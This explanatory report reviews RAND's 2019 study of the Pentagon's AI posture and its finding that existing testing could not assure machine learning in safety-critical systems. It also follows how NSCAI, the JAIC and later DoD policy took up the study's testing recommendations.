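# RAND's 2019 study of Pentagon AI and its findings on testing machine learning

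## What was the study, and how was it done?

In December 2019 the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization in California, published *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019). The researchers found that AI verification and testing, both inside and outside the US Department of Defense (DoD), were still "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications", especially in safety-critical systems. These are systems whose failure can kill, injure or cause other serious harm, such as air-defense batteries and aircraft flight controls. By AI, the researchers mostly meant machine learning, in which developers fit a statistical model to large amounts of data instead of writing out rules by hand. Deep learning, a branch of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks, had brought rapid progress in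 recognizing images, speech and text over the previous decade, and DoD wanted to use it widely.

### Who asked for it, and who paid

The study originated in the *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019*, which became law on August 13, 2018. In section 238(e), Congress gave DoD's senior official for AI a year to complete a study of advances in AI and of DoD's "competitiveness" in it. The official had to consult experts in government, universities and industry, and to recommend changes in organization, talent, research spending, data standards and legislation. Testing was not on that list, but the RAND team included it in the framework they devised for the study. In section 1051, Congress also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an independent advisory body.

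DoD already had an office for this purpose, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan had ordered created in June 2018. Its director, Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2019 that the JAIC was to speed the delivery of AI to the forces, spread its use across DoD and synchronize existing work. Synchronizing that work would include coordinating every AI project above $15 million a year, according to *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (Shanahan, 2019). The JAIC's small staff was made up mostly of officers on six-month loan from the armed services. FedScoop's *Pentagon lacks tools, support to scale AI, says RAND report* put its initial funding at $93 million and DoD's request for fiscal 2020 at $268 million.

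In December 2018 Shanahan asked RAND's National Defense Research Institute (NDRI) for an independent assessment "in the spirit of" section 238(e). DoD did not name him the senior official for AI coordination, the post Congress had described, until October 2019.

When the RAND team met the congressional staffers who drafted the provision on January 11, 2019, the staffers asked for an inward look at whether DoD was in a good position to build and buy AI. The JAIC also advised the team to focus on DoD rather than its rivals. The provision's word "competitiveness" had seemed to call for a comparison with China and Russia, and at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in December 2018, the armed services subcommittee had presented the provision as part of its response to rivals' investments, particularly China's. The staffers said they already had plenty of reports on AI technologies and their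 possible military uses. They wanted this one to stay above the level of individual programs, though they welcomed some "myth busting", and to use a method that others could reuse for other technologies. The study therefore offers no evidence on whether any other country's military tests AI better than DoD does. *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, a later summary by Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021), placed that comparison outside the team's mandate.

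NDRI is a federally funded research and development center, a private nonprofit that works for the government under a long-term contract. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers* dates NDRI to 1984 and names the Pentagon's acquisition office as its primary sponsor. A primary sponsor approves all of a center's work. RAND's *About NSRD* lists the others who commission research from NDRI, including the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the Navy, the Marine Corps and the defense intelligence agencies. GovConWire's *RAND Receives $417M DOD Policy Research Support Contract* reported on a later agreement, worth $417 million, which ran to the end of 2025.

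DoD paid for this assessment of itself, and the office that commissioned it, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), had a stake in the answer. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Efforts Disorganized* (2019) found it unsurprising that the study recommended more power for the JAIC. The article also cautioned that RAND, though highly respected for independent scholarship, is not known for challenging the premises of DoD's questions. That criticism has some force here, because Tarraf and colleagues openly started from the assumption that AI would transform military work and that DoD should therefore spread it as widely as it could. Three of the four reviewers worked at RAND, and the only outsider, Frank Kendall, had been the Pentagon's acquisition chief until 2017.

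The conflict of interest is a greater concern for the advice about the JAIC's own standing than for the testing finding, which is unlikely to have pleased an office whose job was to get AI into use quickly.

### What the study meant by testing

Tarraf and colleagues used the term verification, validation, testing and evaluation (VVT&E) for all the work of establishing that a system does what it should. Other bodies call the same four activities TEVV. They divided this work into two kinds, according to who relies on it. Verification and validation (V&V) lets a system's designers trust its design. Testing and evaluation (T&E) lets managers judge whether the system meets its requirements, and lets users and operators establish trust in it. Engineers often separate verification, which checks that a system matches its specification, from validation, which checks that it meets the real need, but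 Tarraf and colleagues treated the two as a pair.

DoD normally tests systems at two levels. Developmental testing helps engineers during design and checks that a system meets its technical specifications. Operational testing checks whether the system is effective and suitable in use. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes operational testing as a measure of whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system, under conditions as close as possible to combat. For software that picks out vehicles in drone video, a developmental test might check whether it finds the required share of vehicles in a set of recordings, and an operational test might check whether analysts do their work better when they use it on a real task. Tarraf and colleagues also examined the difficulty of verifying the technology earlier, while it is still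 in research.

### Three classes of military AI

How much assurance a system needs depends on where it will be used. Tarraf and colleagues chose not to define AI because their interviewees did not agree on a definition. Instead, they sorted its military applications by four factors.

| Factor | Easier end | Harder end |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the operating environment | Tight | Largely outside DoD's control |
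| Data, computing power and communications | Ample | Scarce |
| Tempo of processing and decisions | Hours or days | Real time |
| Consequences of failure | Negligible, with recovery possible | Significant |

Two tasks that look alike to a user can be far apart on these scales. Tarraf and colleagues compared two image recognition tasks, identifying cats in web pictures at an office in the Pentagon and identifying missile launchers in satellite imagery in real time during a battle. The first was feasible in 2019, but the second may not have been.

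The study uses these factors to sort AI into three overlapping classes. Enterprise AI, such as software that manages service members' health records, works in calm, controlled settings, usually within the United States. Operational AI, such as the Patriot air-defense system, works in conditions that an enemy is trying to disrupt. Mission-support AI falls between the two. The study's example is Project Maven, which Shanahan led before he joined the JAIC. Maven uses machine learning to help analysts search video that drones film in the theater of operations, but the processing takes place in the United States.

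Tarraf and colleagues called the scheme a simplification. The four factors are independent in principle and fit on a single scale only because they tend to vary together. Some of the examples fit it poorly. An error in a health record can injure a patient, so "negligible" understates the harm that at least some enterprise AI can do. Operational AI was also not new, since Patriot entered service in the 1980s, long before deep learning, but the team judged the large-scale use of recent machine learning in combat to be distant. As a rule of thumb, they expected investments begun in 2019 to produce wide deployment within five years for enterprise AI, in five to ten years for most mission-support AI, and after more than ten years for most operational AI.

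### How the team gathered its evidence

RAND's team examined how well DoD could build or buy, test, field and maintain AI at scale, meaning beyond pilots and demonstrations. The team called this DoD's "posture" and divided it into six dimensions: organization, advancement, adoption, innovation, data and talent. Testing is one of the framework's eighteen components and falls under advancement, along with research and prototyping. The team reported its findings on advancement and adoption together because AI developers train, field and retrain a system in repeated loops, which does not fit DoD's usual sequence of development, purchase and upkeep.

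Most of the evidence came from interviews. The team held 68 with federal officials and experts, 59 of them in DoD, and another 34 outside government, 25 in industry and nine in academia. The academic interviews were at seven universities prominent in computing and engineering. The companies included Microsoft, Lockheed Martin, investment banks and hospitals. The team chose the banks because they, like DoD, apply AI in a wide range of ways. Hospitals resemble DoD in having a patchwork of computer systems built by contractors.

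Each interview lasted about an hour and followed a prepared but flexible list of questions. The interviewers took notes rather than recordings, hoping for franker answers, and promised not to quote or identify anyone. They then used qualitative analysis software to sort several hundred pages of notes into a tree of topics. One branch covered the state of AI testing, with separate subtopics for DoD's needs and capabilities and for how other organizations made sure their AI performed as intended.

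For each dimension, a single lead researcher assigned all the detailed topic codes. Tarraf and colleagues noted that this removed any concern about agreement between coders, but it also meant that nobody checked whether a second reader would have coded the same remarks the same way. The testing finding rests partly on the team's own expertise. Many interviewees treated verifying AI as if it were the same as verifying ordinary software, and the team's specialists, whose fields included control theory, machine learning and software engineering, overruled them.

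The team supplemented the interviews with six historical case studies, which covered DoD's past with AI, software development, cyber operations, unmanned aircraft, the "offset strategy" of countering an opponent's strengths with technology, and Big Safari, an Air Force program. The team chose the cases from suggestions by RAND colleagues and drew lessons from each, without formally comparing them. It also reviewed DoD's AI spending using program-level data from the 2019 and 2020 budget requests, but the annex with the results is not public.

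### What it left out

The study was a broad strategic assessment, so FedScoop's description of RAND as an "independent auditor" is misleading. The published method includes no trial of any AI system and no review of test plans or test results, so the study does not show how DoD's individual test programs performed. Tarraf and colleagues acknowledged that the study's breadth had limited its depth, and that each of the six dimensions could have been a separate study.

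The JAIC, which sponsored the study, excluded ethical principles because DoD had already given that subject to the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers. The team also wanted to interview more companies than it could get access to. It lists five technology firms, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palantir, but not Google.

The team did not interview anyone at the national laboratories, the intelligence agencies (apart from their research-funding arm), or other federally funded and university-affiliated research centers. Omitting the research centers probably matters most for a finding about testing. The Department of Defense counts testing and verifying performance among the tasks of its systems engineering centers, one of which the MITRE Corporation runs. Staff at these centers might have known of methods that the interviewees did not.

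The list of interviewed organizations also lacks the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which independently oversees DoD's operational testing. Since the team had committed to naming every interviewee's organization, it very likely interviewed nobody there. Testing still had some representation, since the list includes the Pentagon's research and engineering office and a Navy office with test and evaluation in its title. The acknowledgments thank J. Michael Gilmore, a former RAND colleague who had directed DOT&E until 2017, for his "helpful perspectives".

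## Why did it find that existing testing could not assure machine learning?

Tarraf and colleagues applied their "nowhere close" verdict on AI verification and testing (VVT&E) to the whole field of AI, writing that this was "not a uniquely DoD problem". One federal interviewee guessed that the large companies built around AI had better methods that they kept private. But people interviewed in industry also described testing as a serious open problem.

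The field lacked assurance, meaning evidence and argument strong enough to justify confidence that a system will perform acceptably in its intended use. Even a system that works well can lack assurance. Danielle Tarraf, the study's lead author, told FedScoop that many AI applications "are not ready yet for prime time in safety-critical systems", which does not rule out uses where errors do little harm.

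### Proof, simulation and their limits

Engineers have two main ways to verify a safety-critical control system, such as the one that keeps an aircraft stable. They can prove mathematically that it has some property for every input in a stated range, or they can simulate its behavior in very many situations. Tarraf and colleagues called proof elegant but said it typically does not scale to large systems. They considered simulation hard to ground in theory, so engineers cannot easily say how much confidence a long run of successes justifies.

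Proof is difficult for a mathematical reason. Many neural networks consist of simple units that either pass a signal on or output zero. Each unit can double the number of cases that a proof has to consider, so 300 units allow up to 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. Good tools rule out huge groups of cases at once, but even they can be slow. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that verifying such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A tool that always reaches an answer may need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster tools approximate the network's possible outputs and sometimes cannot decide. Researchers published the NP-completeness result in 2017, so this part of RAND's argument already had firm support.

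Proof and simulation also share a weakness because both rely on a model of the world that leaves things out. For example, a proof that a drone avoids every obstacle its sensors detect does not cover a wire too thin for the sensors to pick up.

For machine learning there was even less to build on, and Tarraf and colleagues called its verification "largely uncharted territory". Tarraf, the lead author, had made the same case two months earlier in *Our Future Lies in Making AI Robust and Verifiable* (2019), a War on the Rocks essay written in answer to a call for ideas from the National Security Commission on AI. Tarraf argued there that the difficulty multiplies when learned components interact with control systems. In a self-driving car, for example, an image classifier (software that sorts pictures into categories) feeds its output to the control loops that steer and brake. The essay helps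 explain the finding but is not independent support for it, since Tarraf also led the study.

### Why correct code is not enough

Tarraf and colleagues at RAND warned strongly against treating AI testing as software testing, as some interviewees tended to do. Testers of ordinary software can compare its written rules with a specification. In a machine-learning system, the code that runs the network can be free of bugs, but the system's behavior comes from millions of fitted numbers. A system that recognizes missile launchers, for example, has no written rule for what one looks like that testers could check. The team regarded software testing as only a small component of AI testing, and as an unsolved problem itself, particularly for long programs and programs that have been changed repeatedly.

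Two failures show the difference between bad code and a bad algorithm. Tarraf attributed the explosion of the first Ariane 5 rocket to a gap in verifying the software implementation, and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents to a gap in verifying the algorithm. The 737 MAX's flight-control algorithm appears to have relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors and ignored all other input. Code that carried out this design perfectly would still have been dangerous when the sensor failed. Tarraf counted both cases as AI in a broad sense, but neither involved machine learning, so they are weak evidence of how often learned systems fail.

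Training data need checking too. If every picture of a launcher in the training set shows a desert, a network may learn to recognize sand. Tarraf and colleagues listed verifying data as a burden beyond verifying models, but acknowledged that they were using "verification" loosely because it was not yet clear what verifying a data set would involve.

### Small changes, large errors

Deep learning is also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which directly undermine testing. Someone alters an input so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but the network misreads it. Tarraf cited a doctored picture of a turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle, and a modified stop sign that another labeled a speed limit sign. She defined a robust system as one in which small changes in the input do not lead to large changes in the output.

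Whenever testers generalize, they depend on a network treating similar inputs similarly. After a network has read one picture of a stop sign correctly, they would like to infer that it will also read nearly identical pictures correctly, but adversarial examples show that it may not. Keeping the network secret is a poor defense, because the same altered input often fools many different networks, and researchers have fooled networks without knowing how they work internally. They have also fooled classifiers for text and malware.

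All eight federal interviewees whom RAND's team asked about such attacks considered them a serious problem with no clear technical solution. Some expected a "cat-and-mouse game" for as long as machine learning remained the dominant approach. One worried more about an enemy confusing a system, so that neither side could predict what it would do, than about an enemy steering it precisely.

### Choosing what to measure

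A system can also do well on a test that measures the wrong thing. Tarraf and colleagues took an example from Lisa Porter, a senior Pentagon research official. She told a House subcommittee in December 2018 that commercial search applications favor precision over recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct, while recall is the share of all relevant items that the system finds.

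In a hypothetical example with numbers that are not RAND's, two systems search 10,000 satellite images for missile launchers, which appear in 100 of them.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 60 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 57 | 95 |
| False alarms | 3 | 205 |
| Launchers missed | 43 | 5 |
| Precision | 95% | 32% |
| Recall | 57% | 95% |

System A is nearly always right when it flags an image, but it misses 43 launchers among the 9,940 images it does not flag. With System B, an analyst examines 300 images instead of 10,000 and misses five launchers, but has to discard 205 false alarms. Tarraf and colleagues reasoned that an analyst looking for launchers needs high recall more than high precision, which favors B.

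Overall accuracy would be an even worse guide, because a program that never flagged anything would classify 99% of the images correctly, compared with 97.9% for System B. Preferring System B assumes that a person checks its flags. If the flags went straight to a weapon, 205 false alarms could be disastrous.

### How many trials would be enough?

Even with the right measure, showing that failures are rare takes a lot of testing. As a second illustration, again not RAND's, suppose that DoD wants 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If the probability of failure in each trial is p, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers need enough trials that a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

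(1 − 0.001)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 2,995.

A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 trials. A computer can quickly run that many stored images through a classifier, if someone has labeled them correctly, but firing even 2,995 missiles at an air-defense battery to test it is impractical. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 flawless trials. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) still described the amount of testing needed for extremely risk-sensitive systems as infeasible.

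The calculation applies to one fixed system, and retraining produces a different one. Tarraf and colleagues noted that fielded systems may need retraining every few days or even every few hours to maintain their performance, and two of their federal interviewees pointed out that VVT&E has to be repeated each time. The systems they had in mind do not learn while in use, but developers retrain them offline on new data and release the new version. A retrained network will often resemble the old one, so the earlier results probably still provide some evidence, but it is hard to say how much when networks are brittle. Rerunning the same 2,995 images does not fully solve the problem, because developers gradually tune their systems to a test set they know.

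The result also no longer holds if the battlefield differs from the test set. The formula assumes that the trials come from the same mix of conditions as actual use, and new terrain, weather or camouflage can change the failure rate. The scores can shift even if the system's error rates stay the same. If only 10 of the 10,000 images showed launchers, System B's precision would fall from 32% to about 4%. An enemy can also make failures more frequent by searching for the one case in 1,000 that fails and then repeating it.

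### Monitoring as a substitute

Some people in industry suggested real-time monitoring as a practical alternative to verification. Instead of establishing beforehand that a system will work, its operators watch it in use and step in when something goes wrong. Tarraf and colleagues replied that this rests on three assumptions:

- The operators can detect trouble early enough.
- The consequences are manageable.
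- Taking the system offline is an option.

RAND doubted that these conditions would hold for DoD, particularly outside back-office uses. A bank can halt a faulty trading program and absorb the loss, but a crew that switches off its air-defense software during an attack may have nothing to replace it with. Errors can also be hard to detect early. A system that overlooks a missile launcher raises no alarm, and a monitor could catch the error only by finding the launcher on its own.

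The reasoning is convincing, but the study publishes little evidence about the monitoring proposal. It attributes the idea to several industry interviews and refers readers to an appendix for details. The relevant part of that appendix describes companies and industry groups developing good engineering practices but never mentions monitoring, so readers cannot tell who proposed it or for what kind of system.

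A related approach uses "runtime shields", which replace an unsafe action with a safer one instead of shutting the system down. This relaxes the third assumption. However, Corsi and colleagues noted that checking every action takes computing time, which can be too slow for fast-moving machines, and that the substitute action may not be the best one for the task. A shield also still depends on detecting danger early.

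### How strong was the evidence?

Tarraf and colleagues reported a consensus among their technical interviewees in the federal government that the field had no reliable methods of verification, validation, testing and evaluation for AI, and that existing methods could not guarantee performance in safety-critical situations. They found this view in 16 interviews. Five of the seven technical academics also raised the testing of machine learning as a concern. The only federal interviewee who dissented accepted that safety could not be guaranteed, but wanted DoD to take more risks with such AI.

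These counts are less precise than they look. The study does not report how many federal interviewees were technical or how many discussed testing, so the 16 cannot be converted to a percentage. The interviewees were also not a random sample, and many had probably read the same research.

Expert agreement is still fairly good evidence that no generally accepted method existed, because these experts would probably have heard of one. It cannot show how often any particular military system failed or how far existing methods fell short, and RAND tested no system that could have supplied that evidence. The judgment "nowhere close" has no defined scale, and it is most persuasive for safety-critical uses and much less so for office software, which the study considered ready for wide use in the near term. The technical case also rests on published research, which had already established the existence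 of adversarial examples and the computational difficulty of proof.

### Does proof scale now?

Formal verification of neural networks has improved a great deal since 2019, but it still cannot handle networks anywhere near the size of the largest models. Researchers measure progress in an annual competition, where tools try either to prove that a network has a stated property or to find a counterexample. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reported that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. One set of problems concerns small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. The original attempts to verify these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of these problems. The runner-up among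 the thirteen tools settled 3,108 problems, and a team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

 

The 94% covers problems that researchers chose with the tools' abilities in mind, so it does not mean that the tools could verify 94% of real systems. Some researchers shrink their networks to make verification possible, although others remove the easy cases. The networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, and many of the properties concern very small changes to an input. In one set, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimeter. Ladner and colleagues wrote that neural network verification "remains an open problem".

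Their figures for image classifiers show how much accuracy can be lost in exchange for a guarantee. One network, trained to be easy to verify, classified 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs correctly. The best tool could certify that the answer would stay correct for only 66.0% of the photographs when every pixel could change by up to 2 steps on a 255-step scale. For a similar network and changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

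The tools also make mistakes. Two established tools gave 94 and 58 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one.

Most of these tools analyze a network as if it used exact arithmetic, but real computers round their numbers. Checking the network as a running program is much harder. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that leading software verifiers can handle networks of at most about 64 to 512 neurons.

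Foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots and many new robots, are still far from being verifiable. Corsi and colleagues therefore split a robot's controller in two. A large model interprets images and instructions and sends a short summary to a small network, with two layers of 32 units, which combines the summary with simple sensor readings to choose the action. They verify only the small network, but for every summary the large model could send, so a misreading by the large model cannot cause an unsafe action in the certified region. Outside that region, a shield guards against unsafe actions. The shielded robots committed no safety violations in three simulated settings, although the certificate is probabilistic.

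The method works because "do not hit anything" can be expressed as distances that a sensor can measure. A verifier needs a precise statement of what to prove, however large a network it can handle, and no comparable formula separates a missile launcher from a fuel truck in a satellite image.

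## What did the study recommend, and who took it up?

Nobody had a reliable way to assure machine learning in 2019, so Tarraf and colleagues asked DoD to help develop the missing methods (recommendation S-2) and to include money for testing in every AI project it funds (T-5). Most of the other nine recommendations concerned organization, data and talent. Four of the eleven were "strategic" (S), meaning that they required a major effort or institutional change, and seven were narrower "tactical" steps (T).

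### Develop the science, and use good practice meanwhile

In S-2, Tarraf and colleagues asked DoD to advance "the science and practice" of AI testing together with industry and academia. They divided the government's share of the work among several institutions:

- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, and the armed services' laboratories would develop the theory.
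- The JAIC would set guidelines within DoD, coordinate the whole effort and keep Congress informed.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, would develop national standards.

Tarraf and colleagues recommended that the JAIC work closely with the Pentagon's research and acquisition chiefs and with DOT&E, the operational testing office. They wanted DoD to lead nationally because the department depends on safety-critical systems.

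Ideally, the researchers wrote, the theory would come first. But organizations were already deploying AI, so the researchers proposed that DoD rely on guidelines and best practices until the theory matured. Some of the companies they interviewed had begun developing their own practices, and the Partnership on AI, a technology-industry consortium, seemed to be moving toward engineering guidelines for certifying machine learning.

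This is a reasonable compromise, because many testing mistakes can be avoided without new theory. A guideline can require testers to report how many missile launchers a system misses, or to keep some images hidden from the system's developers. But it cannot provide the missing guarantee, and a program office might treat compliance as proof of safety. S-2 also has no rule for deciding when a safety-critical system should stay out of service until better methods exist.

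### A testing budget with no figure

Recommendation T-5 is that "all funded AI efforts should include a budget for AI VVT&E" (verification, validation, testing and evaluation). Tarraf and colleagues called it a "forcing function", meaning a simple requirement that would make developers plan for testing from the start. The version in the study's summary also covers "any critically needed testing infrastructure", which could include simulators, test ranges and labeled data.

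Neither recommendation sets a sum or a share of spending, and Tarraf and colleagues did not add one when they restated them in 2021. A single percentage would not have suited every project, since software that guides a missile needs much more testing than software that sorts office documents. But the team could have tied the amount to its own four factors, especially the consequences of failure. As written, T-5 would let a program manager comply by setting aside a token amount.

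The rule would also have been hard to apply. Tarraf and colleagues found no agreement within DoD on what counted as an AI investment, and DoD's budgets did not separately record AI that was a small part of a larger platform. The rule could therefore have missed a learned component inside an aircraft or missile, even though testing matters most in such systems. The team also recommended reviewing all of DoD's AI investments every year or so. That review could have exposed missing test budgets, but the team did not link it to the rule.

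### A coordinator without authority

The JAIC was poorly equipped to lead this effort. Tarraf and colleagues had found that it could catalogue other offices' AI programs but could not direct those offices, control their budgets, or halt a program that departed from DoD's strategy. They could not determine whether the JAIC could submit its own long-term budget request. Shanahan's appointment as DoD's senior official for AI coordination in October 2019 did not solve the problem. Breaking Defense reported that the JAIC could still give the armed services only "guidance", not direction.

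Tarraf and colleagues offered two remedies in another recommendation, S-1. DoD could give the JAIC authority over the services' AI budgets and staff, which would probably require help from Congress. Or it could, without new legislation, set up a council of the services' AI leaders, chaired by the JAIC's director, and strengthen the services' own AI organizations. The director would also appear before DoD's top management forum at least once a year. The team acknowledged that the first, stronger option ran against a recent reform in which Congress had deliberately shifted power over acquisition from the Pentagon's central offices to the services. Under the council option, the JAIC would still need the deputy secretary of defense to compel anyone to act.

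The lack of authority was a bigger obstacle to T-5 than to the guidelines in S-2, because an office can write testing guidelines without controlling anyone's budget. Tarraf and colleagues suggested that the JAIC could concentrate on standards and best practices if it never got stronger powers, although they expected slower progress that way. But requiring every program to pay for testing takes someone who can withhold money from those that don't. The deputy secretary could have done this, though T-5 does not assign the job to anyone.

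### DoD's first response

DoD welcomed the study but did not commit to any of its recommendations. Dana Deasy, the chief information officer and Shanahan's superior, called it "a thorough and thoughtful critique" in a December 2019 statement quoted by MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. He said DoD would use it, along with recent reports from NSCAI and the Defense Innovation Board, to field AI faster. The quoted statement did not mention testing.

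A JAIC spokesman, Lieutenant Commander Arlo Abrahamson, told MeriTalk that DoD "has not been standing still" since it commissioned the study. He said DoD and Congress had reached some of the same conclusions and were taking "incremental steps" to let the JAIC fulfill its mandate. He was claiming that DoD had come to these views on its own, and his remarks concerned the JAIC's powers more than the testing of AI.

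### The ethical principles of February 2020

On February 24, 2020, DoD adopted five ethical principles for AI. The "reliable" principle requires each AI capability to have explicit, well-defined uses, and requires DoD to test and assure its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. The principle covers more of a system's life than T-5, which focused on research and design. Limiting a system to defined uses also makes testing more meaningful.

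However, the principle provides no money and does not explain how to do the testing. It also calls for assurance that, according to RAND, nobody could yet provide for safety-critical machine learning. It does not specify whether DoD should comply by keeping such systems out of service or accept weaker evidence and call it assurance.

The principles grew out of a proposal that the Defense Innovation Board approved on October 31, 2019, before RAND published its study. The similarity on testing is therefore not evidence that DoD followed RAND's advice.

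### NSCAI's proposals in 2020

NSCAI went into far more detail. Its *First Quarter Recommendations*, published in March 2020, listed AI testing and robust machine learning as two of six priorities for federal research. The latter included ways to measure how vulnerable a system is. These two priorities match the scientific half of S-2.

Unlike RAND, the commissioners also put a dollar figure on part of the work, asking Congress for an extra $50 million for NIST to lead the development of national testing standards and improve the tools for measuring what AI can do. The money was part of a proposal to roughly double federal spending on non-defense AI research to $2 billion in fiscal 2021. The president's budget request for the same year would have cut NIST's overall research funding by 19%. The commissioners named no amount for DoD because they wanted more time to assess how it set its research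 priorities.

They turned to DoD's own testing in NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations* (2020), published in July. DoD traditionally tested systems late in development, as they approached use. The commissioners wanted testing to continue throughout development and service, because it is hard to assure how an AI system will behave in unfamiliar conditions. They recommended a common testing framework with, among other things:

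- requirements that testers can check and that reflect realistic use
- measures of performance that include resistance to attack
- rules for retesting when a system's use or environment changes
- quality standards for training and test data

For instance, a shared set of tests for software that finds objects in overhead images would let DoD compare competing products and help it find a replacement if one of them was compromised.

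The commissioners pointed to Tesla as a model for updating fielded systems. The carmaker collects data from its customers' vehicles, updates its models in a controlled environment and tests the changes before sending them out. This deals with part of the retraining problem, but Tesla's cars drive on ordinary roads every day, while a system built for a major war may have little exposure to its real operating environment until the war begins.

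The commissioners wanted the secretary of defense to "appoint and resource a lead entity" that would complete the framework within six months. They did not name the JAIC. Having the secretary appoint and fund the lead would have addressed part of the weakness in RAND's plan, although an appointment alone would not give it control over other offices' budgets. Six months might be enough to agree on procedures, but not to fill the scientific gaps, and the commissioners wrote that many testing methods still needed significant research.

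Their analysis of funding also reveals a weakness in T-5. The commissioners found that the services' laboratories struggled to maintain test facilities because money came project by project, with no stable funding for upkeep or technical support. RAND's rule would also have put testing money into individual projects, so ten projects might build ten small simulators and abandon them when the projects ended. The commissioners instead recommended shared tools, and test beds for commercial AI at federally funded and university-affiliated research centers or other contractors. They also asked Congress to raise a $6 million cap on laboratory infrastructure projects so that laboratories could invest in equipment and test beds. A requirement like T-5 could still be useful alongside shared facilities, since each project would need money to use them.

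On the same day, the commission (NSCAI) also published *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which gave guidance to all departments and agencies working on national security. It advised them to document the data and methods used to test a model, and to specify when a system needed retesting or retraining for a different setting. This is the sort of interim good practice RAND had in mind in S-2, but agencies were free to ignore the advice.

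### The 2021 final report

NSCAI came closest to RAND's finding in its final report of March 2021. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, NSCAI's published summary of the report's chapter on the subject, said that traditional testing could not provide enough assurance that AI would perform as intended. The commissioners concluded that "an entirely new type of TEVV will be needed" (TEVV is their abbreviation for VVT&E).

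The commissioners took the phrase "justified confidence" from an international engineering standard, under which greater dependence on a system requires stronger grounds for confidence. This helps determine how much assurance is enough, which RAND's "nowhere close" verdict leaves open. The amount depends on the use, and the commissioners wanted officials to decide it case by case.

The commissioners' recommendations cover nearly all of S-2. They called for more federal research on testing, new testing policies and tools at DoD, and standards and measures that NIST would develop with industry and academia. The summary contains no equivalent of T-5's requirement that every project budget for testing. The commissioners also favored monitoring more than RAND did. They wanted systems designed to detect anomalies in their own components and limit the damage from errors, but warned that attackers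 could exploit the monitoring itself.

The commission's position on weapons is harder to reconcile with RAND's. In a January 2021 draft of its final report, NSCAI said that existing DoD procedures "are capable of ensuring" that the United States fields safe and reliable AI-enabled and autonomous weapons. It based this judgment partly on DoD's legal reviews and on a 2012 directive that requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons.

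The two positions can be compatible, because a good procedure can keep an inadequately tested weapon out of service even when no adequate test exists. But the people running the procedure have to recognize when testing is inadequate. In a table of research needs, the same draft calls it a key challenge to know how much testing, and what kind, is enough to establish an acceptable level of risk. The commissioners' confidence therefore rested more on senior officials' judgment than on any technical method of assurance.

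### Putting the advice into practice, 2020–2022

The JAIC did some practical work on testing through the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform it was building for AI development. NSCAI expected the tools it proposed to help the JAIC extend the platform's testing capabilities. Many of the people RAND interviewed were enthusiastic about the platform, and some thought the JAIC should formalize testing standards. But NSCAI noted that the platform's software tools would serve the JAIC's own development work first. Although a shared platform could make testing easier for programs that chose to use it, it could not force others to test their systems.

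Congress strengthened the JAIC somewhat in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, which placed it under the deputy secretary of defense and gave it limited authority to award contracts, but no control over the services' AI budgets. RAND had wanted the JAIC to lead the testing effort, but in 2022, less than three years after the study, DoD folded it into the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

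In June 2022 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved DoD's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, a plan for putting the ethical principles into practice. One of its goals is to earn the trust of military users through training and a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and user feedback. This goal resembles the practical half of S-2, but it relies more on monitoring than RAND's team thought wise outside back-office uses. It has no budget requirement like T-5. The goal also repeats a commitment from Hicks's May 2021 memo on carrying out the ethical principles, so it traces most clearly to the Defense Innovation Board.

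### Influence or agreement?

There is some evidence that the RAND study influenced NSCAI, but that evidence concerns organization rather than testing. In their March 2020 recommendations, the commissioners listed the study among several earlier reviews of DoD's problems and wrote that some recommendations from those reviews had led directly to reforms, without specifying which. They cited the study again for Shanahan's appointment as senior AI official, in support of their proposal that the JAIC's director report directly to the secretary of defense or the deputy. Tarraf and colleagues had reported that interviewees suggested a direct reporting line. The commission had therefore consulted the study while working on the JAIC's position, but that does not show that the study changed the commission's mind.

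No such link appears for testing. The notes to NSCAI's July 2020 testing recommendations cite Tesla and the Defense Business Board, another Pentagon advisory panel, but not RAND. The notes to the published summary of the 2021 chapter do not cite RAND either. The study may still have influenced the commissioners, who already knew of it when they made testing a research priority. But they could easily have reached the same view from the technical research, which was widely known by then.

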